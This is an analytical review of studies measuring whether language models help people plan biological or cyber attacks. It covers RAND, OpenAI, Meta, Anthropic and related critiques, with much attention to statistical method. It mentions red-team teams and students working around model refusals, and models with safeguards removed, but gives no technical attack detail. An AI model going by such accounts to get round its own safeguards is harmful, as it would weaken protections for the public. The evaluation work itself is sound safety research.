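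The logs contained some alarming answers. Mouton and colleagues call these "unfortunate" and reserve "harmful" for outputs that would substantially increase the danger a malicious person poses. They describe four of the worst, which dealt with choosing an agent, growing one, delivering a toxin and evading restrictions on drones. They say that all four generally matched what was already online, and that they saw no answer that gave a team a meaningful advantage. This check has the same weakness as 1a3orn's searches, which is that the people checking already had the answers in front of them. The scores are better evidence because the internet-only teams had to find information without seeing those answers.

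### Three extra teams

All three extra teams used a model to work on the third scenario. Two were made up of people with relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and the lowest of all 15.

These two teams most resemble the people whom a chatbot is supposed to make dangerous, and the models did not bring them up to the level of the other teams. How much the models helped them is unknown, because no equally inexperienced team tried the task with the internet alone. A team that scored 2.12 with a model might have scored 1.2 without it, or 2.5.

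RAND added the last team partway through, after seeing the others struggle to get help from the models. The team's members had a lot of experience with language models, including getting past refusals, but no background in biology or operations. Their plan scored 5.24, the highest in the exercise. The two main teams that had a model in the same scenario averaged 2.81.

After reviewing the logs and talking to the team, Mouton and colleagues concluded that the strong biology grade came mainly from diligent reading of academic papers, rather than from the model or the team's skill in using it. The team had not relied on the model for the central tactics of its plan either. The researchers suggest that the academic literature was a more reliable guide than the chatbot, and perhaps more worrying.

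The score calls for some caution. This team started and finished later than the others, and only four experts graded its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' grades by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would bring 5.24 down to about 4.7, which is below the best of the main teams but still remarkable for people with no background in the subject.

Mouton and colleagues inferred that the make-up of a team probably affected its score more than access to a model did. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reached the same conclusion. Three teams are weak evidence for this, but the main scores are consistent with it, since teams with identical tools differed by up to 2.7 points. Such large differences between teams also explain the wide interval, and they can easily hide a modest effect of the model.

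### How far the result reaches

Walsh objected mainly to RAND's conclusion that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, because the exercise tested only whether people could write a plan. Walsh added that the same differences in score might have been significant with many more participants, and that policymakers cannot tell which kinds of model the result covers because RAND did not name the models. Walsh would also have liked a systematic comparison of why the plans failed, since two plans with the same grade can have different faults.

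The objection about wording is fair. The report says that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023, but it also says that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The data support the second statement better than the first. Every plan fell short, which shows that the task was hard for everyone but not how much a model helped along the way.

Planning is also only the first step in an attack. The Global Terrorism Database, which Mouton and colleagues consulted, lists 36 biological weapons attacks among 209,706 attacks over about 50 years, or roughly 0.017%. Those 36 killed an average of 0.25 people each. These figures suggest that most of the difficulty lies in obtaining materials, doing laboratory work and avoiding detection, so a better plan might rarely lead to a successful attack. However, a model might also help with laboratory work, which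 the exercise did not test.

Reviewers have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions than the data support. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed RAND's exercise and three other early studies, and concluded that access to the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet alone. More usefully, they observed that no RAND team had a model without the internet, so nobody knows how useful the models would have been on their own. They also noted that Gryphon Scientific had been involved in most of the studies they reviewed, which makes those studies less independent of one another than they appear.

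A later and much larger planning study is consistent with RAND's result on biology. Gupta and colleagues tested four domains in 2026, with a newer model and participants who had less training than RAND's, and ranked biology as the domain of least concern. RAND has also published a contrary view. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) judged three models from 2024 capable of guiding motivated users. They based this judgment on dialogues with the models and had no internet-only group for comparison.

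The most serious limitation for questions about open-weight models is that both models RAND tested had safeguards and often declined to help. The result is much weaker evidence about a model like Llama 2 once someone has altered it to stop refusing. Mouton and colleagues thought that the models then available without safeguards might be less capable, but that later ones could be both more capable and less restricted.

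Refusals probably do not fully explain RAND's result. Model B answered more readily than model A, and one of its teams said it could easily get around the safeguards, yet model B's teams had the lower scores. The team that was best at getting past refusals did not get its plan from the model. Still, this evidence comes from only five teams, and a model that answered every question might have saved the others considerable time. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, and lists this as one possible reason its result differed from RAND's.

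## OpenAI's GPT-4 study of experts and students

Patwardhan, Liu and colleagues at OpenAI published their experiment with GPT-4 within a week of RAND's announcement. One hundred people answered questions about making biological weapons. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant by the test OpenAI applied. People have since cited the scores both as reassurance and as a warning.

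### Participants, tasks and grading

Fifty participants had a PhD in biology and professional experience in a wet lab. The other fifty were at student level and had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly split each cohort into 25 people who could use only the internet and 25 who could also use GPT-4.

Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had supplied some of RAND's participants, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. OpenAI calls the stages ideation, acquisition, magnification (producing the agent in quantity), formulation (preparing it for use) and release. Each participant did all five in random order. Each task dealt with a different agent and process, so that nobody would learn a complete route to one weapon. Walsh mistakenly wrote that the experiment used just one threat scenario.

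Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours, whereas RAND's teams had seven weeks. All but two finished in time, and the median time was about three hours in both cohorts.

OpenAI took unusual care to stop the internet-only groups from using AI. Participants in those groups could be disqualified for using a chatbot or the AI answers built into search engines. A proctor watched the experts' screens in person, and OpenAI confiscated their phones. The evaluation had a control group and randomisation, although Gupta and colleagues later wrote that it had neither.

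The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the standard version from June 2023, which could refuse. Neither version could browse the web or run data-analysis tools, but participants could do their own searches. OpenAI gave everyone some training in how to question a model and how to spot invented facts. Nobody in the model groups had to use GPT-4, and a small share never did, so the study measured the effect of having access to it, which may be smaller than the effect of using it well.

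A Gryphon specialist with a PhD in virology graded the answers against a detailed key, without knowing which participants had GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the grades, and OpenAI used a model to check them again. Each answer received scores from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included every key step), completeness (whether it gave the details needed to carry out those steps) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how hard they found it.

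### What changed with GPT-4

Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Innovation scores were low in every group, and GPT-4 did not raise them, perhaps because well-known methods were enough for the tasks.

GPT-4 didn't save time either. Each task took roughly 20 to 30 minutes with or without it, and both groups rated the tasks about equally hard. People with GPT-4 opened fewer web pages per question, so they seem to have replaced some web searches with queries to the model.

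On two of the five tasks, magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 were as accurate as experts who had only the internet. The gap between students and experts on these tasks was probably small even without GPT-4. An average gain of 0.25 points over five tasks adds up to only 1.25 points, so the students cannot have gained much on both tasks unless their scores fell on others. The students were also more advanced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two cohorts.

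### Why longer answers can score higher

The completeness scores may partly reflect how much detail people wrote down. OpenAI noticed that model users gave longer answers with more relevant details. Language models tend to give long replies, which users can copy in full, while people reading web pages may leave out a detail they recognized as important.

Suppose two participants each find eight of ten necessary details. The first pastes in a reply that lists all eight, while the second writes down only five. The grader sees a gap of three details, although both found the same information. OpenAI said further investigation was needed to tell whether the gain in completeness was real or only reflected what people recorded.

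OpenAI raised this problem only for completeness scores, but it could also affect accuracy scores. If an answer left out a preliminary step, the more advanced steps in that section earned no points. Walsh points out that someone who made one early error and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who got nothing right. An expert might omit a step because it seems too obvious to mention, while a model's list would probably include it.

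This could explain part of the difference between the cohorts. OpenAI found that the experts' version of GPT-4 wrote longer lists than the students' version, with 18 items against 10 in one example. The graders weren't told which answers came from a model, but they may also have recognized them by their long, orderly lists. A future study could limit the length of answers, or question participants afterwards about what they had found.

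### The Bonferroni correction

OpenAI reported that none of the differences it found were statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which adjusts for running many tests at once. *Etymologia* (2015), a short explainer on the method, gives the example of five tests. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, each test of a model that has no effect has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so five tests have up to a 25% chance of at least one. The correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With five tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.01 (0.05 ÷ 5), which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

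OpenAI ran many more than five tests, because it compared average scores with and without GPT-4 for each measure, task and cohort. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons, which would put the cut-off at 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001. OpenAI does not state the number it used, so this figure is inferred from its description.

A stricter cut-off makes real effects easier to miss. With 25 people in each group, a single one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 0.7 standard deviations at a cut-off of 0.05. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. At a cut-off of 0.001, the chance of detecting the same gain falls to about one in four. OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*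 (2026) calculated that a later trial needed about 75 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting the effect its planners expected, which was that a model would roughly double the success rate.

### Marcus's objection

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its paper that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in a newsletter essay that this result was the one that mattered. The correction guards against researchers trying many comparisons and reporting the one that happens to look interesting. OpenAI began with an obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. Marcus argued that a single test of that question needed no correction, and that by applying one OpenAI had underreported the risk, probably by accident.

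Statisticians have made the general argument too. Rubin (2024), in *Redundant Multiple Testing Corrections*, distinguishes a joint claim from separate claims about individual hypotheses. If OpenAI wanted to say that GPT-4 helps with at least one of the 50 things it measured, it needed the correction, because each extra test gives that claim another chance to appear true by chance. Running other tests doesn't make a separate claim about total accuracy more likely to appear true by chance. Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, objects that the correction makes the meaning of one finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. Under the correction, the experts' gain in accuracy became less convincing because OpenAI had also asked them how difficult the tasks were.

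Marcus is largely right about this. Accuracy was the natural main measure, and adding up each person's five scores gives a fair test because everyone counts once. But as far as its paper shows, OpenAI had not chosen that test beforehand. It could equally have highlighted total completeness or time saved, in either cohort. If OpenAI had been willing to report whichever of ten such totals looked best, the significance cut-off should be 0.005. Marcus wanted a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test, which would settle the matter.

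The footnoted result may also be weaker evidence than "significant" suggests. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which make a 0.05 threshold as easy to meet as a 0.10 threshold in the more common two-sided test. The footnote gives no p-value and does not make clear whether it refers to the experts alone. If it does, and the experts' gain of 0.88 points only just met the threshold, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to +1.9. A smaller p-value would mean a narrower interval.

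Marcus also cited weaker evidence, OpenAI's count of people who scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, a level OpenAI treated as more concerning. On the formulation task, one of the 25 internet-only experts reached that level, compared with four of the 25 with GPT-4. Marcus wrote that one could read this as experts being four times more likely to succeed with a model, and he found it shocking that OpenAI had not pointed this out.

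Five successes are too few to support a fourfold effect. If the same five experts would have passed with or without GPT-4, random assignment alone would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. A 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from roughly 0.5 to 33, so the data are compatible with GPT-4 halving the success rate. Marcus also picked this task from ten combinations of task and cohort, the kind of selection the Bonferroni correction is meant to guard against.

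Marcus also noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached the threshold with GPT-4 than without it. He compared this to flipping five coins and getting tails every time, a chance of 1 in 32. But coin flips are independent, and the same 50 people did every task. If the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, all five results would tend to favor GPT-4. If ability carried over completely from task to task, the chance would be 1 in 2, so the true figure is somewhere between 1 in 32 and 1 in 2.

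### Missed dangers and false alarms

OpenAI did not treat its null result as reassuring. It had designed the study as a tripwire to warn of a dangerous model, and wrote that for this purpose missed dangers are "potentially much more costly than false positives". Much of modern statistical practice, by contrast, aims to prevent false alarms. A tripwire that catches a real gain only one time in four is not much use. Marcus and OpenAI disagreed less about the importance of avoiding missed dangers than about which result should be presented as the main finding.

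Without the correction, 50 independent tests of a useless model at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false alarm about 92% of the time. Gupta and colleagues also require a minimum gain of a tenth of the scale, which would be 0.9 points here because scores run from 1 to 10. The experts' gain of 0.88 falls just short. The conclusion can therefore depend heavily on a threshold that nobody knows how to set, and OpenAI said it did not know what size of gain would be dangerous.

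GPT-4 without refusals probably improved the biologists' written answers, by anywhere from very little to nearly two points on a ten-point scale, though some of that gain may come from fuller note-taking. Students using the standard version gained 0.25 points, which is hard to distinguish from no gain.

In one popular summary, Peppin and colleagues say the study found "no statistically significant uplift", which is accurate but leaves out a gain that may well be real. In another, Walsh says the results would have been significant without the correction, but the footnote supports this only for total accuracy.

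### Experts, students and refusals

The experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students, but the study cannot show why. The experts knew more biology, and in a sample of conversations OpenAI reviewed, they asked more detailed questions. They also used a different model from the students. A keyword search found refusals in about 10% of student conversations and 1% of expert ones. Students also spent a fair amount of time trying to get around GPT-4's safeguards, which left them less time for the task.

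Familiarity with chatbots probably does not explain the gap. About half the students used language models every day, while very few of the experts did, and OpenAI found no link between past use and accuracy.

The gap might also be due to chance. If each cohort's gain has a standard error of about 0.5, as a borderline result for the experts would imply, the difference between the gains has a standard error of about 0.7, which is larger than the observed difference of 0.63.

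Still, an advantage for experts would fit the two earlier exercises in which people who already knew the answer got far more out of a model than others did. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a later forum post, argues that studies should pay more attention to experts, because models will help them first and their gains matter more for the worst outcomes. Marcus was also more worried about the experts in OpenAI's study, because few students reached the 8-point threshold even with GPT-4.

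OpenAI soon ran a larger set of comparisons for its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety assessment of its next major model. It again worked with Gryphon on questions covering the five stages. It randomly assigned both experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. Novices could now have the unrestricted version too, which removed the main flaw of the earlier design.

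OpenAI published the pass rates only as a chart and rated the biological risk "low". *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an independent analysis from later that year, estimated from the chart that novices passed 20–30% of the time with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, while experts with the internet passed 30–50%. A forum post also titled *GPT-4o System Card* concluded that the model "clearly boosts users" on these tasks, though OpenAI had not said so. The post also found it puzzling that novices scored about as well as experts.

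If these readings are right, GPT-4o roughly doubled the novices' pass rate, a much larger effect than the quarter-point gain students got with GPT-4. The newer model may have been better, or the lack of refusals may have made the difference, but numbers read off a chart are a weak basis for deciding which. They still make it risky to treat the January study as evidence that models of that generation gave novices no help.

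Novices and experts scored similarly, which raises doubt about the tasks. People with doctorates should score clearly higher on a test of biological knowledge than people who have taken one or two courses. If they don't, the test may mainly measure how well people search for information and write it down, and a model could improve both skills without making anyone more capable in a laboratory.

### When the internet already has the procedures

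From participants' search histories, OpenAI found that papers with step-by-step procedures and troubleshooting advice, even for quite dangerous pathogens, were easier to find without GPT-4 than it had expected. Since biological terrorism remains rare even though so much is online, it concluded that attackers were more likely to be held back by a lack of wet lab access and expertise in fields such as microbiology than by a lack of information.

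If people using only the internet can already find the procedures, a model can do little to help with finding them. The small gains in OpenAI's study may therefore reflect how much was available on the web as well as the limits of GPT-4.

The answers left plenty of room for improvement, however. Only one in 25 experts using only the internet scored 8 or more on formulation, and very few people in any group scored 9 or 10 on any task except ideation. People could find dangerous procedures quickly but seldom turned them into a complete, accurate answer in half an hour. Any uplift from GPT-4 was therefore more likely to come from combining sources and filling in missing steps than from revealing secrets.

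In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, describes a stark difference between having a model put the information together and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". OpenAI's experiment offers at best modest support for this. The experts' answers improved with GPT-4, but neither the experts nor the students worked faster or found the tasks easier.

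Later models can combine more of the information by themselves. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that all the models OpenAI tested, including open-weight ones from other developers, seemed able to combine information across the same five stages. That test involved no human users, so it did not measure uplift.

OpenAI's finding also depends on the web staying as it was. If publishers and databases removed the most dangerous procedures, a group using only the internet would do worse, and the same model could show more uplift. An open-weight model that had learned from those pages would still contain some of that information.

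## Llama 3.1 405B and the dispute over practical know-how

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model nearly six times the size of the Llama 2 version used in the hackathon. Meta had tested whether the new model helped people plan chemical or biological attacks or break into computers, and found no significant uplift over the internet alone in either case. Eleven months later, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*. They named Llama 3.1 405B as one of three models that could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

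Both conclusions could be right, because Meta compared people who had the model with people who did not, while Brent and McKelvey checked whether the model's instructions were correct. How much correct instructions help depends on how much of the necessary know-how can be written down, and on whether people could have found the same text elsewhere.

### Meta's planning trial

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the model family, briefly describes the chemical and biological trial. Teams of two had six hours to write a fictional attack plan covering four stages, from acquiring an agent to delivering it. In some teams neither member had formal training, and in others both had some training and practical experience in science or operations. The control teams had only the internet.

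The other teams also had a Llama 3 model, either 405B or the smaller 70B. It could search the web, read PDFs and run calculations, and Meta had given it hundreds of relevant scientific papers. The model was therefore better equipped than GPT-4 in OpenAI's January trial, which could not browse the web. The supplied papers also favoured the teams with the model, because the control teams had to find their own. That makes a null result a little more persuasive.

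Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored every stage of each plan on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and chance of success. They revised their scores after comparing their reasons for them, much as RAND's judges had. Meta then combined the scores into one total for each plan.

Meta found "no significant uplift" overall, for either model separately, or for chemical and biological scenarios separately. The paper doesn't report the number of teams, scores, p-values or confidence intervals, so nobody outside Meta can work out how large a gain the trial could have missed. RAND's published scores make that calculation possible for its exercise.

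Meta ran a preliminary study and a power analysis, which it says ensured that the sample was large enough, but it does not state what size of effect the trial could detect. A trial with 20 teams in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.9 standard deviations. With 80 teams in each group, it would have the same chance of detecting a gain of about 0.45. The smaller trial would often miss a gain that most people would consider important.

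The subgroup results the paper mentions do not separate the untrained teams from the partly trained ones. Separate results would have been useful because RAND had no comparison group without a model for its least experienced teams, while Meta's trial included untrained people and had a proper control group. The paper also doesn't say whether the models could refuse to answer, which is a serious omission for an open-weight model.

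After discussing the results with experts, Meta judged the risk from releasing the models to be low. The trial supports that judgement to some extent, since the design was sensible and RAND had found much the same with earlier models. But readers have to trust Meta's account of the result, and Meta wanted to release the model.

### Meta's hacking trial

Meta published more about its hacking trial, in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 62 employees, of whom 31 were experts in offensive security and 31 were "novices" with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each volunteer first had one hour to attack a practice system on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, using search engines but no language model. Each then had another hour for a different challenge of similar difficulty, using Llama 3.1 405B as well as search engines.

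Wan and colleagues counted how many phases of the attack each person completed and measured how long each phase took. The phases ran from surveying the network, through finding and exploiting a weakness, to gaining greater control of the system.

With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and took 9 minutes and 12 seconds less per phase on average. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and took 1 minute and 44 seconds less per phase. Neither group's change was statistically significant. No novice completed every phase, with or without the model.

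Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible" in one place and any benefit to novices "marginal and inconsistent" in another. A 22% rise does not look negligible, but they don't publish the counts behind it. The rise would amount to about seven extra phases among 31 people if the novices averaged one phase each without the model, and about fourteen if they averaged two. They describe the result better in the summary's list of limitations, where they note that success rates varied so much that the trial could detect only large effects.

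Nine minutes is a substantial saving in a one-hour task, but Wan and colleagues add that the phases novices finished faster would not have taken them much longer without the model.

The order of the two hours is a bigger problem. Everyone worked without the model first, so novices may have done better in the second hour partly because they had just practised. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this. They also say a benefit could have been hidden because some sessions may have run into scheduled meetings, and because some volunteers hesitated to interrupt the model's long replies, wanting observers to have the complete output. Meta could have separated the model's effect from the effect of practice by having half the volunteers start with the model.

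Novice volunteers said that using the model took less mental effort and felt that they learned faster. One expert found it good at weighing up possible next steps but poor at identifying a specific method of attack. Similarly, when Meta tested the model working alone in a simulated ransomware attack, the model surveyed the network efficiently but failed in every attempt to exploit a weakness.

A model like that would help people orient themselves in the subject, which experts do not need, but everyone would still get stuck at the same point. This fits the results, in which novices were somewhat faster, experts were about the same, and no novice finished. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 had instead found a larger gain for experts than for students. Neither study's difference between the groups is reliable enough to support strong conclusions.

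### The argument that models can supply know-how

The planners in Meta's study never had to carry out their plans. Brent and McKelvey, who consider what happens when someone tries, argue that safety assessments underestimate the risk by assuming that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice. OpenAI reasoned this way in its 2024 assessment of its o1 models. According to Peppin and colleagues, OpenAI thought o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but that non-experts would still lack "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

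In their reply, Brent and McKelvey first cite the Norwegian ultranationalist Anders Breivik, who carried out demanding chemical syntheses and built a bomb before his 2011 attacks without any formal scientific training. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, a February 2026 essay on the RAND paper, describes the record he kept as part laboratory notebook and part instruction manual. He had to choose among alternatives, work around practical constraints and repeatedly find out what had gone wrong. Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. They also review past efforts to document how to construct pathogens, which they take as evidence that text can convey such tasks.

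From these cases they list "elements of success", the parts of a technical project that a language model could describe in words, such as acquiring materials and performing procedures. The list breaks the single, mysterious barrier of tacit knowledge into separate abilities that can each be tested.

Brent and McKelvey then held dialogues with Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering the virus, and that the test case applies to other viruses too. They conclude that these models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They call for tests based on their list, but concede that it may be too late for such tests to do much good.

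The study's result seriously challenges the claim that text is useless because the skill is entirely hands-on. It is much weaker evidence that the model helps people more than the internet alone, because the study had no internet-only group.

The Norwegian case is also some evidence against uplift. Breivik had no language model and relied heavily on what he found online. If his success shows that a determined amateur can learn a difficult technical task from text, it also shows that the web was already good enough for at least one of them. A model might have saved him time or allowed someone less persistent to succeed, but one case cannot establish either, and it doesn't show how many others tried and gave up.

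The dialogues have the same weakness as the earlier demonstrations, because Brent and McKelvey had already worked out what a complete answer should contain. They knew what to ask for and could recognise a bad answer. People without that advantage got far less out of the same models in the Llama 2 hackathon and in Esvelt's test.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Part of the dispute is about what "tacit knowledge" means. The idea goes back in the natural sciences to Michael Polanyi, who argued in the 1960s that science depends on learned practices and traditions as well as explicit methods. Some people use "tacit" for knowledge that cannot be put into words, and others use it for knowledge that nobody has written down yet. Under the first definition, no text can supply tacit knowledge, whether a model or a person writes it. Writing out a procedure would show only that the written parts were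 never tacit, and something else may still be missing.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, the 2023 paper by Sandbrink, uses a more helpful division into three kinds.

| Kind | What it consists of | Could a model's text supply it? | Where else people get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Adjustments and judgements that people could explain but often leave out of written procedures | Often, if the model has the right information | Colleagues, training courses, detailed manuals and videos |
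| Somatic | Muscle memory, such as how to handle a pipette | Hardly at all | Practice, ideally with someone watching |
| Communal | Know-how spread across a team or several fields | Disputed | Working in such a team |

The last two columns partly go beyond what Sandbrink wrote. Sandbrink expected AI assistants to lower the weak and communal barriers but leave the somatic one largely unchanged. The later disagreement is mostly about which kinds of know-how an attacker needs.

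### The case for hands-on skill as the barrier

Peppin and colleagues argue that better information would change little by itself, because someone with a plan still needs specialist training, equipment, materials and a deep understanding of laboratory procedures. They found no empirical study connecting information from a language model to success in any of those later steps. In December 2024, they wrote that the dangers of AI in biology were still in the future, and they recommended that researchers study the whole chain from intention to release.

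They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. One of their two sources is Esvelt's testimony to the US Senate, where the number was part of a warning. Thirty thousand is still a large number of people who might each start a pandemic. More importantly, the figure does not measure how many others a model would add.

A table that Peppin and colleagues adapt from a 2018 National Academies report also complicates their case. It lists some tasks as needing large, well-funded teams but others as needing only common laboratory skills and basic equipment, so hands-on skill is a high barrier to some projects and a moderate one to others.

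Olvera explains more fully in *Tacit Knowledge* why practice matters. Instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, but biologists learn to carry them out through something like an apprenticeship. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to measure a liquid correctly. Written procedures may include instructions to do something "gently", but how gently depends on the material and equipment. A beginner who gets this wrong may ruin a sample without knowing why.

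Olvera's main historical example is the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had an estimated $1 billion and a team of specialists but failed to harm anyone when it sprayed what it believed was anthrax in Tokyo. Olvera blames a lack of experience with the particular steps. Sandbrink had used the same example to suggest that a chatbot might have helped the cult. Since the cult made several mistakes of different kinds, its failure is consistent with both views.

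One reader who had worked with DNA replied to Olvera that the essay exaggerated slightly. The reader thought ordinary coordination and a first-year university course would be enough for most of the work it described. The reader also considered the cult freakishly incompetent and doubted that later attackers would be as inept.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the strongest case that practical know-how is a barrier in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Soviet institute designed a biological weapon and sent samples and extensive written procedures to a plant in Kazakhstan. Production there took five years. The plant's staff were professionals with state support, but they could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site took three further years of testing.

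Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to treating tacit knowledge as a collection of tips that someone could write down. Skilled people do some things unconsciously and could not explain them. Some knowledge belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. A novice also cannot tell whether a model's advice is right. This last point has some laboratory support. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that mid-2025 models frequently gave novices incorrect advice.

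The Soviet plant is good evidence that documents can fail to transfer a skill, but its implications for chatbots are less clear. The staff needed people who could answer questions about what was going wrong at their own site. A model can answer questions too, but it has never done the work, and in a text conversation it cannot watch the user work. The plant also had to produce a weapon in quantity, so its experience is weak evidence about a small group with a more modest aim.

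### SecureBio's case that the barrier is overrated

In October 2026 scientists at SecureBio, the non-profit where Götting works, took up that last point in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to estimate how long each skill takes to learn.

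Jia and colleagues think a beginner can learn simple manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They estimate that learning to follow a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, as does learning to recognise common failures. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier to novices, but argue that the simplest route to misuse does not require it, and that the need for basic laboratory skill is therefore a poor safeguard.

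Their evidence is mainly about how common these skills are. American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Each year 7,500 students compete in iGEM, an international contest in engineering biological systems, and amateurs work in community laboratories or at home.

These numbers are hard to compare with the estimate of 30,000 capable people, because they cover people with basic training, while the estimate covers people with particular skills and access to materials. Which is more relevant depends on whether the simplest route is as easy as Jia and colleagues believe. Public sources cannot settle that question, probably because publishing the technical details of weapons would be dangerous.

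The evidence is also weaker for someone working alone than for a student on a course, who has teachers, equipment that works and people to ask. Jia and colleagues allow more time for learning without supervision, but their times are estimates from experience, and nobody has checked them in a trial with isolated beginners.

If Jia and colleagues are right about how easily people can learn the practical skills, anyone assessing biological weapons should worry more, but it does not follow that language models add much. They give the wide availability of training resources as one reason the skills are easy to learn, and an internet-only group can use those resources too. Their argument therefore raises the estimate of what people can already do without a model. They leave the effect of AI to a later essay.

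Still, a lower laboratory barrier would make any uplift at the planning stage more dangerous. In the earlier example, one would-be attacker in ten gets past planning, and one in a hundred of those can do the laboratory work. A model that gets everyone past planning adds 90 successful attackers for every 10,000 people who try. If the laboratory work is easier than people thought, and one in ten can do it, the same model adds 900.

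The dispute over tacit knowledge therefore bears on how much harm a given uplift would do, but not on whether a model gives any uplift.

### If know-how can be written down

Brent and McKelvey's argument depends on text being able to convey know-how, since otherwise a language model could not pass it on. But if text can convey it, the same know-how may already be in manuals, videos, online forums and the methods sections of papers. Neither the web nor a text-only model can supply know-how that does not fit into text.

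This doesn't prove that a model adds nothing. A useful adjustment may be published only in an obscure thesis, and a model may find it faster. Other know-how may never have been written down, although a specialist could easily explain it. A model might work it out from related cases, or it might invent something plausible but wrong.

A model is most likely to add something when advice depends on the user's own situation. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises that every procedure has to be adapted to local equipment and conditions. A manual or video is the same for everyone, but a model can respond to a user's description of their equipment or of what went wrong. On the scale that Jia and colleagues propose, this would help most with recognising common failures and adapting procedures. A model might do part of a supervisor's job in those tasks, and let a beginner learn in closer to the time that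 supervised students need.

None of the novices in the hacking trial finished, even though Llama 3.1 405B could respond to whatever they reported and they liked working with it. This gives some reason to doubt that such help is enough for people to succeed.

Future systems may also go beyond text. Olvera notes that AI can give real-time feedback on video of someone's laboratory technique, which could help even with muscle memory. Instructional videos cannot give this feedback, and Brent and McKelvey's dialogues did not test it.

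A fair test of Brent and McKelvey's argument would give one group a model and another group good manuals, videos and time to search, then ask both to do harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty. If both groups did equally well, Brent and McKelvey could be right that know-how can be put into words, and Meta could be right that its model added little to what people already had.

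## Anthropic's trials of successive Claude models

In repeated trials, Anthropic has compared people who plan a biological weapon with Claude's help to people who use only the internet. The trials suggest that newer models give more uplift than older ones, but Anthropic changed the task, the grading and the participants along the way, so comparing the published ratios directly is misleading.

### The 2023 statement

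Anthropic's first study had no comparison group. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours in which biosecurity experts tried to get dangerous information out of the company's model. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. It did so rarely in most of the areas the experts studied, but more often in others.

Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with using the internet alone, a claim 1a3orn later questioned, and could let them do things they could not do without it. It judged both effects "likely small today" but growing, and worried that the risks could become real within two to three years. It withheld the details as too sensitive and reported no comparison group that used only the internet, so readers could not check what the model added. It did say that comparing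 models with a search engine would be a very important experiment.

### Two tasks and four models

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, published in February 2025, reports two trials in which participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed scoring guide. Anthropic used nearly the same design for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

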